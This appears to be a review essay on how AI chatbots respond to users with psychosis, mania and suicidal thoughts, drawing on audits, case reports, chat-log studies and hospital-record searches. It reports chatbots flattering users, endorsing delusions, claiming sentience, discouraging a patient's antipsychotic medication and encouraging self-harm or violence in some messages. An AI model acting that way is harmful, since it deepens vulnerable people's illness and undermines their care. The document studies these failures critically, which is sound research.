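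In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, 2026), Shen, Hamati and colleagues tested how ChatGPT responds to messages with psychotic content. They based 79 messages on a standard interview for psychosis risk, covering unusual thoughts, suspicion, grandiosity, perceptual disturbances and disorganised speech, and matched each with a control message of similar length and style but without psychotic content. On 28 and 29 August 2025, they sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT: the free version, the paid default GPT-5 Auto, and its predecessor GPT-4o. Clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

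The psychiatrist Gratzer reproduces an exchange in which a user claimed that a cosmic council had appointed them to guide humanity and asked what their priorities should be. ChatGPT called this a profound calling and listed priorities. Nothing in the reply was rude or factually wrong, and it would be a good answer for a novelist.

All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages than on the control messages. The odds of a worse rating on the psychotic messages were 43 times as high for the free version (95% confidence interval 18 to 113), 14 times as high for GPT-4o (6 to 37) and 9 times as high for GPT-5 Auto (4 to 21). A second analysis, which modelled the three versions together, gave odds ratios of 26 for the free version and 8.5 for GPT-5 Auto.

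The headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, treats an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. If the clinicians had marked down 10% of the replies to control messages (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 26 would mean that they marked down about 74% of the replies to psychotic ones, or about seven times the rate. That would still be a very poor result. The control messages contained no signs of illness to miss, so the comparison shows that ChatGPT has difficulty with psychotic content, but not that it answers most people badly.

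Suicidal messages are more explicit, and developers have worked on them for longer. In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski sent 29 chatbots messages based on a standard clinical scale, with the risk of suicide gradually rising. None met the original criteria for an adequate response. Just over half met a relaxed standard that the researchers called marginal, and the other 48% were inadequate. Pichowicz told Science in Poland that the most common error was giving a wrong emergency number. Many chatbots gave American numbers when they did not know the user's location, and only slightly more than half gave the right local number after the user named a country.

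Chatbots sometimes recognise a warning sign and still respond badly. Medvedeva, Boyko and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and mental health*, gave five chatbots indirect messages suggesting an eating disorder, delusions or suicidal plans. In the eating disorder case, all five warned about the danger of rapid weight loss but still drew up a severely restrictive diet. All five helped the user with possible delusions to find like-minded people. One recognised the suicide risk but still gave the user the requested information. None suggested a psychiatrist in any of the cases. This is a brief conference abstract on a handful of messages, so it cannot show how often these failures occur, but larger experiments have also found that chatbots can notice distress without acting on it.

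### What a long conversation does to the replies

Shen and colleagues sent each message in a fresh session, but the cases that worried them involved very long conversations. An LLM's context window is the amount of conversation it can take into account. In the original ChatGPT, this was about 3,000 words. Some current models accept more than a million tokens, so a conversation can continue in the same direction for weeks. Models also pick up patterns from the text in their context window, which is called in-context learning. If 50 earlier replies treated a delusion as real, the most likely next reply will too.

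Nicholls and colleagues measured this effect by giving different models the same conversation history. One of the researchers had spent 116 turns in ChatGPT playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The chatbot, running GPT-5.0 Instant, had taken on a name, claimed to be conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence. On 16 December 2025, the team sent five models test messages, such as one about hiding these beliefs from a psychiatrist, after no history, the first 50 turns or all 116. The history was presented as if the model being tested had written the chatbot's side. Human raters scored all but five of the 200 replies for risky behaviour, such as validating the delusion, and safe behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. The five were left out because the researchers had revealed the test in them.

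| Model | Released | Risk (0–3) | Safety (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.12 | 2.35 |

These averages, from Nicholls and colleagues, don't show the effect of conversation history. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. With no history, it denied having emotions or consciousness. After 116 turns, it described itself as an emerging mind and responded approvingly to a veiled message about suicide. Gemini also got worse. Grok changed less, mainly because it was already risky with no history (1.65). But the two safer models' safety scores rose as the evidence of illness built up.

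The experiment was limited to one fictional user with one delusion, and each model answered each message only once. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also objects that it covered only five models, that its script was not fixed in advance, and that the AI was not an object of the delusion. The first objection is fair. The second matters less because every model received an identical transcript. The third is hard to reconcile with a script in which the chatbot claims to be conscious and several test messages concern its feelings for Lee.

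Aquilina and colleagues tried to separate the effects of delusion and distress on chatbots' replies. They created 30 fictional users based on 40 published cases and had another LLM play each user in a 16-turn conversation with the chatbot. Each user had two versions, only one of which held a delusional belief. Both versions became equally distressed and ended with thoughts of harming themselves or others. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama 3.3, the model that Ni and colleagues had tested, did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%.

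The weaker models detected the distress but responded to it differently when the user was delusional. When the researchers asked them to rate the distress, they rated it as moderate in at least 88% of the critical turns with a delusion and at least 94% of those without. During the most dangerous phase, OLMo 3, a small open model, pointed the user towards professional or other support in 37% of its replies when there was no delusion, but in only 8% when there was one. The stronger models, by contrast, intervened more when the user was delusional.

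Aquilina and colleagues blame what they call narrative debt, meaning that each time a chatbot accepts a delusional premise without question, it becomes harder to challenge the belief later. Longer runs of accepted premises went with fewer interventions in delusional conversations (a correlation of −0.44) but with slightly more in the others (+0.26). Emotional validation went with fewer interventions in both, so it does not explain the difference. The scores by Nicholls and colleagues also suggest that flattery is not the main danger. GPT-4o scored 1.00 out of 3 for praising the user but 2.13 for accepting the delusion as true.

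Having the model assess the user's distress before it replied reduced harmful replies overall, but not when the user was delusional. Having it check for delusions, and giving it guidance on how to respond, did reduce its endorsement of them. However, the models couldn't check for delusions reliably. OLMo 3 missed 80% of the delusional turns, and one Llama model wrongly flagged as delusional 62% of the turns that involved only distress.

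### Does the chatbot lead or follow?

The users in these experiments are scripted or simulated, so the results show how a person's messages affect a chatbot but not how the chatbot affects the person. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for influence in both directions in 390,447 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. An LLM labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the chance of further ones, from either the person or the chatbot, with an effect that fades over time.

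A version in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the data far better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. The user's delusional messages had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and was the larger of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's delusional messages also made its own later ones more likely, which is consistent with narrative debt. This effect halved in about two and a half turns. Averaged over whole conversations, it was the largest effect and roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion.

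This method can't prove cause, because it only tests whether one side's messages help to predict the other's. Something outside the conversation, such as a week without sleep, could drive both. For about a third of the user messages that the LLM labeled delusional, most human raters disagreed. Many of the 19 people came from a support group for those who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so they don't represent users in general. A controlled experiment would settle whether one side's messages affect the other's, but it would mean exposing vulnerable people to a chatbot that encourages their delusions, which Mehta and colleagues rightly call unethical.

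### Replies that are safe on paper but hurt

The tests so far mostly reward a chatbot for challenging a false belief and referring the user elsewhere, but both can go badly. Aquilina and colleagues summarise clinical guidance on psychosis, which is to acknowledge the person's distress without agreeing with the belief, and to avoid blunt confrontation. Contradicting a delusion outright often does not work. A cold reply that corrects the user and gives a phone number could therefore score well in a test but end the only conversation the user was having about the problem.

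There is some evidence that safe models differ in how much they dismiss users' emotions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at not endorsing delusions, but on a scale from 0 to 2 for dismissing the user's emotions, Claude's replies scored 0.71 and GPT-5.5's scored 0.38. The measure is weak, because human raters often disagreed about what counted as dismissive.

Abrupt refusals are easier to count. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real users' conversations to newer models and used a program to detect refusals in the replies. The program classed 5.4% of replies as refusals and another 6.5% as disclaimers. The refusal rate was 13.6% in conversations chosen because the original chatbot had validated feelings about self-harm. It is unknown whether those users would have felt protected or rejected.

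Opinions differ on whether a chatbot should simply refer a user in distress to a hotline. Pichowicz wants it to state plainly that it cannot help and that the person should seek professional help immediately. This is clear, but it depends on the hotline number being correct, and in that study it often wasn't. It also assumes that someone who has just confided in a chatbot will start again with a stranger. In the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, the safer models often drew on the existing relationship, said that their earlier replies had been a mistake, and then urged the user to get help, which could make the change of tone feel less like a betrayal. This seems like the better approach, but the experiment did not test it on people in distress.

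Stigma has received somewhat more attention. In a 2025 conference paper, Moore and other researchers gave it as one reason LLMs could not safely replace mental health providers. Researchers have paid less attention to blunt prognoses, such as the one in a reply to the woman with cancer. *Comparing the Perspectives of Generative AI, Mental Health Experts* set the outlook that four chatbots gave in August 2023 for a person with schizophrenia against the views of professionals and the public. This comparison can show whether a chatbot is too pessimistic, but not how a pessimistic answer affects the patient who reads it.

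None of these studies showed the replies to people in distress and measured how they felt afterwards. For now, the claim that technically safe replies cause harm rests on clinical experience and common sense. I would not dismiss either, but we can't use them to estimate how often such replies cause harm.

### Two broad audits

Two larger studies from August 2026 tested many models on many kinds of conversation. Moore and colleagues built DelusionEval from the chat logs of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had shown one of 16 behaviors linked to delusions. They gave a newer model the conversation up to each of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. Another LLM judged the replies and agreed with human raters about 78% of the time.

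These are the shares of replies that showed each kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Original chats | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional, such as endorsing a false belief | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relational, such as professing romantic feelings | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The first column is high because the researchers picked conversations that had gone wrong. Comparing the other two columns is fairer and shows a large improvement. GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63% of the replies that called for it, compared with 25% in the original chats. Other companies' models varied widely. One version of Grok 4.20 gave delusional replies 70% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 64% of the time.

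Chatbots responded worse when the conversation history was longer. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 more messages of earlier conversation raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also gave more delusional replies as the history grew. This seems to contradict Nicholls and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.2 became safer with more context. The difference may come from the conversations used. Lee's conversation escalated steadily, in a way that a model could identify as illness, whereas hundreds of messages from a real person probably include plenty of ordinary talk that makes the warning signs harder to detect. If so, the result from real conversations is the better guide to what happens outside a laboratory.

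*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a wider audit. The researchers paired each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six things a user might want, such as reassurance or approval for a risky plan. An LLM played each of these 30 users in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another LLM scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

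Replies to simulated users with psychosis or mania were the most concerning, and replies to those with obsessive-compulsive disorder were the least. Healthy simulated users who wanted the same things got much safer replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary kindness can harm people with particular illnesses. Encouragement is good for most people with a new project, but it can worsen mania in someone who has stopped sleeping. Reassurance can likewise keep an anxious person avoiding what they fear. Each reply may look fine on its own, so the problem is hard to catch with a filter that checks one message at a time.

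Replies generally became more concerning as a conversation went on, but the rise could be interrupted. In 482 conversations, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Replies over the next five turns were safer by about 0.4 points. The effect is small, but it came from changing one message, and it supports the idea that a chatbot's own earlier replies contribute to the rise.

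### How newer models compare with older ones

Most comparisons favour newer models. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, newer versions generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest and therefore best average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Because Claude models had played the users and judged the replies, the team retested Claude with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still the lowest. *Between Help and Harm*, which tested chatbots on crisis messages, found that GPT-5 nano was significantly safer than GPT-4o mini. The largest audit, by the nonprofit Transluce, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to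 help with tasks such as writing farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent.

The main exception is the study by Shen and colleagues. Their co-author Amandeep Jutla told Dolan that they saw no difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, although OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as safer. The study used 79 psychotic messages, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. The first release of GPT-5 may also have been not much better in practice. In September 2025, GPT-5.0 Instant encouraged Lee's delusion for 116 turns. Three months later, GPT-5.2 Instant had the lowest risk score of the five models that were given the transcript. Much of OpenAI's improvement may therefore have come in late 2025 rather than with the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

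A later release date does not guarantee a safer model. Three models released within a week of one another in November 2025 ranked at opposite ends of the table by Nicholls and colleagues. In DelusionEval, newer and larger Gemini models were not reliably better, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed more relational behaviour than the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%). Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer before replying made no clear difference. Models now differ at least as much between companies as between generations, and a person in distress cannot easily tell how safe their chatbot is. Developers can also build the weaker open models into apps without telling users which model they are talking to.

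### Are scripted conversations a fair test?

Researchers or other LLMs wrote the messages in these tests, so none came from people who were really ill, and some of the simulated users were trying to make the chatbot fail. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the LLM playing the user had instructions to draw out unsafe replies and could end the conversation once it got one. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the risk. That seems too strong to me, since most people don't try to make a chatbot behave badly. I read their scores as showing where chatbots fail under pressure.

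Other features of the tests make chatbots look safer than they are. Shen and colleagues sent single messages, and even the longest simulated conversations are short compared with those in case reports, which can run to thousands of exchanges. Researchers also usually test models through a programming interface, without the memory and hidden instructions of the commercial apps people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes an audit that compared the interface with the apps directly. The difference could be large. When Moore and colleagues replayed conversations to GPT-4o, it gave far fewer delusional replies than the original chats contained, although GPT-4o had written most of those. The selection of bad conversations explains some of the gap, but missing memory and product settings may explain the rest.

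The evidence that simulated conversations are realistic is better than the objection suggests. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate excerpts from their simulations, and the clinicians considered 80% broadly plausible or genuine and only 1% clearly artificial. The simulations may still be unrealistic in ways the clinicians didn't notice, and Nicholls and colleagues doubt that an LLM can reproduce how a person in crisis behaves over a long conversation. DelusionEval avoids this problem by using text written by real people, and it too found delusional replies in every model family and worse behaviour with longer histories.

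The percentages in these studies should not be applied to the public, but comparisons between models and between conditions are more reliable, especially where different methods agree. Even tests that use real transcripts have an unavoidable weakness, because the user's next message is always the one they sent to the original chatbot. They might never have written it if they had received a better answer.

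## What harm has been documented among real users?

Researchers have looked for harm to real users in case reports, accounts from users and their families, saved conversations and hospital records. Most of this work concerns "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that appear or get worse during heavy chatbot use. It is not a formal diagnosis. According to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and his colleagues prefer the term "AI-associated psychosis" because they don't know how the psychosis and the chatbot use are related.

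### Patients whose doctors read the conversations

In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic. She had depression, anxiety, and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder treated with a stimulant. After losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she started using GPT-4o. She used it for ordinary tasks, but also asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him and that nobody could download his whole consciousness. But it also listed traces he had left online, told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were becoming real, and assured her that she was not crazy. After another sleepless night, she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she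 could talk to her brother.

The delusions resolved on an antipsychotic, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she returned to long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother. By then ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate. Pierre and colleagues think this second episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

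When doctors suspect that a drug is causing a side effect, they can stop it, see whether the patient recovers, and sometimes restart it to see whether the problem returns. Ms. A's relapse can't serve as a similar test of the chatbot because, by the time she fell ill again, she had resumed her long conversations with it, was off the antipsychotic and back on the stimulant, and had just lost sleep. Nobody can tell which of these was responsible.

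*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, then slept about five hours over six nights. He believed that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. His long conversation with the chatbot continued until he was in the emergency department, and Shah and Morrin had the transcript.

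ChatGPT, again running GPT-4o, gave him some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan, but overall it treated his state as a spiritual awakening. When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug, partly, he said, because of the chatbot's advice. Doctors then detained him under the Mental Health Act, and he agreed to take olanzapine once he was on the ward.

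Shah and Morrin consider the drugs a likelier cause of the illness than the chatbot. The patient was still mildly manic when he entered a second hospital, although his care plan had kept him off ChatGPT for weeks, which fits their view. But his refusal of medication is a separate harm, and a chatbot's reply can contribute to it whatever caused the illness. This link is also uncertain because people with mania often refuse treatment anyway, but the transcript contains the advice, and the patient himself connected it with his decision.

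A chat log can also draw attention away from other explanations for a user's symptoms. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions and perceptual hallucinations whose parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot on her phone. Over three months, the chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, a racing heart, confusion that came and went, and a week of total insomnia. These can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain, and her doctors investigated her extensively for one.

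The simplest causal chain in the published cases involves bad information rather than a chatbot agreeing with the user. Two papers, one by Shah and Morrin and the other by Pierre and colleagues, cite a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide, reportedly at a chatbot's suggestion. Bromide poisoning is a known cause of psychosis, so the main uncertainty is what the chatbot told the patient. Harm of this kind may be more common than the published cases suggest, because nearly all the research on real users starts from psychiatric patients or people who report delusions, and so would not include someone who took the wrong dose of a heart drug on a chatbot's advice.

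### Accounts from a support group

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots and for their families. The group collected the accounts through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90.

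Clinicians judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%) and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those 102. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious (47 of the 102). Grandiose beliefs appeared in 58 accounts and persecutory beliefs in 35, and Morrin and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why grandiose beliefs were more common. Of all 185 accounts, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% a relationship breakdown and 17% job loss. Eleven accounts mentioned suicidal thoughts, four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide, and only eight accounts described a recovery.

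Two clinicians rated each account, and on delusions they gave the same rating 70.8% of the time. That sounds better than it is, because raters who agree only by luck still agree quite often. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters agreed about delusions 70.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.52, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement and puts the raters about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa was also 0.52 for whether the chatbot had validated the beliefs, but it was 1 for deaths by suicide, which require less interpretation. Many accounts were short and did not describe how firmly the person held a belief. A third clinician settled the disagreements, but a different team could easily have reached a total noticeably above or below 102.

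The raters suspected a new mental illness, rather than a flare-up of an old one, in 45% of the accounts. This would matter a good deal for judging cause, but it is one of the least reliable figures in the study (kappa 0.35). The form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Only 9% of their accounts mentioned one, compared with 55% of the accounts users wrote themselves, so some of the apparently new illnesses were probably old ones that the writer did not know about or mention. The same form did ask directly whether the person had become isolated, and isolation was 54 percentage points more common in accounts from relatives and friends than in users' own.

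In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that in April 2025 OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic update to GPT-4o and a feature that let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. They also acknowledge that the cluster may only reflect growing use. The form opened in August 2025, when the events of that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds.

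Everyone in the sample had chosen to report a harm, so the sample can't show how common such harm is. Nobody checked the accounts against medical records. Two of the researchers receive OpenAI funding for other work, and the support group's chief executive is a co-author, so the possible conflicts of interest at least favor opposite sides.

### What 19 people's chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses saved conversations, which do not depend on anyone's memory. They came from 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. Some of these people came through the Human Line Project, so a few may also have written one of the 185 accounts. The logs contain 391,562 messages, most exchanged with GPT-4o, and appear to be the same ones Mehta and colleagues used to model how users and chatbots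 influence each other.

The researchers had an LLM check every message for 28 kinds of behaviour. In a sample that they also labelled themselves, the LLM matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time. It labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or implying that the chatbot was sentient.

Moore and colleagues report sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages in one place and more than 70% in another, perhaps because one figure is an average over messages and the other over people. Their definition is broad enough to include replies that sum up what the user has just written, which good listeners also do and which made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. The more troubling finding is that 37.5% of the messages attached grand importance to the user or the user's ideas, for example by suggesting that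 an idea could be worth billions.

The users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and it encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages. The chatbot encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged them in 16.7%. (One passage gives 17% for encouragement, apparently a mix-up with the figure for discouragement.) One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

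Conversations tended to run more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot sent it. Romance may keep people talking, but people who already intend to have long conversations may also be more likely to become attached.

These logs are the best evidence that commercial chatbots have sent such replies to real people in serious trouble. Journalists had confirmed events described in some of them. But the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions and had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether the same chatbots flattered contented users just as much. They also had few medical details, and only four people gave their age or gender.

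### Two searches of health records

When cases come from volunteers, nobody knows how many other users came to no harm, but a hospital can at least count the patients among whom its cases arose. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the psychiatric records of the Central Denmark Region, which serves about 1.4 million people. According to Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026), they scanned more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings that ChatGPT had generated for them. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two of the researchers read them all.

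The researchers concluded that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 cases. In six cases, the chatbot appeared to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about self-injury. Five patients with eating disorders had used a chatbot to fixate on calories, and a few others had become more manic or used one compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts. In the notes, the researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks.

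*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* describes a search for reports "compatible with" harm. This is a loose standard, since a patient who asked about self-injury could count as a case even if the chatbot had replied well.

A team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee did a similar search, and *JAMA Psychiatry* published the results in October 2026. According to the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, they looked for AI keywords in the records, kept patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis, and had three raters read the notes, which left 73 patients. The raters classed 28 as having AI psychosis, meaning that chatbot use had made their symptoms worse. Another 17 had used chatbots in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. The remaining 28 had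 delusions about AI, but their notes did not mention chatbot use.

The table shows both searches, with figures from Petrova and from Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| All patients searched | nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Any possible harm | 38 (7 per 10,000) | not counted |
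| Worse delusions or psychosis | 11 (2 per 10,000) | 28 (1.3 per 10,000) |

The rates for delusions and psychosis are close, given that the two teams worked in different countries and used different definitions. Both are almost certainly too low, because clinicians seldom ask about chatbots. Diel and colleagues found that three in ten of the German outpatients they surveyed had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, whereas chatbots appear in the notes of 0.2% of the Danish patients. The two groups of patients were different, and the Danish search period began before ChatGPT existed. But if even 3% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, that would be about 1,600 people, or 13 times as many as the search found.

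Psychiatrists may leave harm out of their notes less often than they leave out chatbot use, because they are more likely to record a patient's belief that ChatGPT is a god than everyday use of it. Østergaard nevertheless calls the Danish cases the tip of the iceberg in Aarhus University's *New research*, which also reports that notes of possible harm became more frequent over time. That rise could reflect more use, more harm or greater alertness among doctors.

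At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (61%) were having their first psychotic episode. The share was 18% among neutral users and 29% among those with delusions about AI alone, according to Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, an article for the Russian science site N + 1. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are hungry for answers about what is happening to them, and she thinks this makes them especially vulnerable to chatbots.

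That is plausible, but there are more ordinary explanations. The patients with AI psychosis were younger than the others, and young adults use chatbots more and are more likely to be having a first episode. Doctors may also take a fuller history when someone arrives with psychosis for the first time, and so hear about the chatbot. With so few patients, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

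The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The months after the release made up only 57% of the search period, so cases did become more frequent. But chatbot use was also growing rapidly, and the notes usually do not record which model a patient had used.

### OpenAI's estimate

AI companies can see far more conversations than any hospital can. Shah and Morrin cite OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to Morrin and colleagues, so the same percentage would be 630,000 people.

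OpenAI produced the estimate with automated analysis, and even a low error rate can greatly distort a count of something rare. If the software wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users who showed no such signs, it would raise about 400,000 false alarms among 800 million people. When Moore and colleagues checked 133 messages that their LLM had labeled as expressing violent thoughts, they agreed with only 82 of the labels. Software can also miss people, such as those who use euphemisms or whose delusions sound like an ordinary business plan.

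Even a perfect count would show only how many people with signs of psychosis or mania use ChatGPT, and some of them would have been just as ill without it. The count is more useful as a measure of how many people better or worse replies could affect.

### Lawsuits and news reports

Most of the public knows about these harms from court cases and the press. Moore and colleagues note that two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. A month later, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards. A complaint presents one side's account and quotes the messages that support it, so its claims remain allegations unless a court rules on them.

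Evidence from criminal cases is rare but can be firmer. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes a British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the queen. Court records showed that a chatbot had reinforced what he told it, but not that it caused the break-in.

In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Hudon (2026) reviewed 71 news articles on such events from September 2025 to January 2026, which described 36 separate cases. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles with complete data, and psychiatric hospitalisation in 12. These figures count articles rather than people, and several articles may cover the same death. Deaths were described in 19 of the 21 articles about minors, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults.

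Doctors' notes record a different mix of harms from news reports. In the Danish study, only six of the 38 patients with possible harm had problems with suicidal thoughts or self-injury, while 11 had worsening delusions. Reporters have good reasons to cover a death, and Hudon suggests that lawsuits also influence coverage because they provide an identifiable family, a defendant and a transcript. Of the 45 articles with data on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. However, psychiatric notes would not include people who died without seeing a psychiatrist.

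The articles also left out much of what a doctor would want to know. One of the 61 relied mainly on police or medical documents, and more than half relied on chat logs or screenshots. In 38 of the 71, the person's psychiatric history was missing or unclear. Only four mentioned any other possible explanation. With these gaps, a reader usually cannot judge whether the chatbot made a difference, though the stories may still be true and Hudon still considers the risk credible.

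### Does the chatbot cause the illness?

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident who wrote up Ms. A's case with Pierre, describes to López González three possible links between heavy chatbot use and mental illness. The heavy use may be a symptom of an illness that has already begun. One of Sarma's patients, for example, showers a lot when becoming manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. The chatbot may also bring on an illness sooner, or worsen it, in someone already prone to it. Or it may cause psychosis in a person who would otherwise have stayed well.

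Sceptics can explain many of the reports as cases of people who would have become ill anyway. If 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, which is in the range that epidemiologists usually find, then 225,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users would have one each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of them would talk to it about their new beliefs while they were falling ill, and some of their families would later find the messages. A few hundred distressing accounts therefore don't prove that the chatbot had an effect, even if all of them are accurate.

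Delusions about AI don't prove that a chatbot caused them, either. People have long included new technology in their delusions, and Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. At Vanderbilt, as many patients had delusions about AI with no record of using a chatbot as had AI psychosis. Pierre and colleagues accept that some of the recent coverage could be a moral panic. The cause is also uncertain in the two best-documented cases, because Ms. A was already badly short of sleep when she first opened ChatGPT, and Shah and Morrin's patient had taken the drugs before he began his conversation.

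The transcripts contain evidence that chatbots contribute to users' delusions, rather than merely attracting people who are becoming ill. Unlike a television that a viewer thinks is sending messages, ChatGPT answered Ms. A with new material, and Pierre and colleagues conclude from her logs that it clearly helped her delusions to form. Statistical work by Mehta and colleagues also supports this, because the chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict the user's later ones. After he recovered, Shah and Morrin's patient described becoming dependent on the replies and ignoring his family, friends and doctors.

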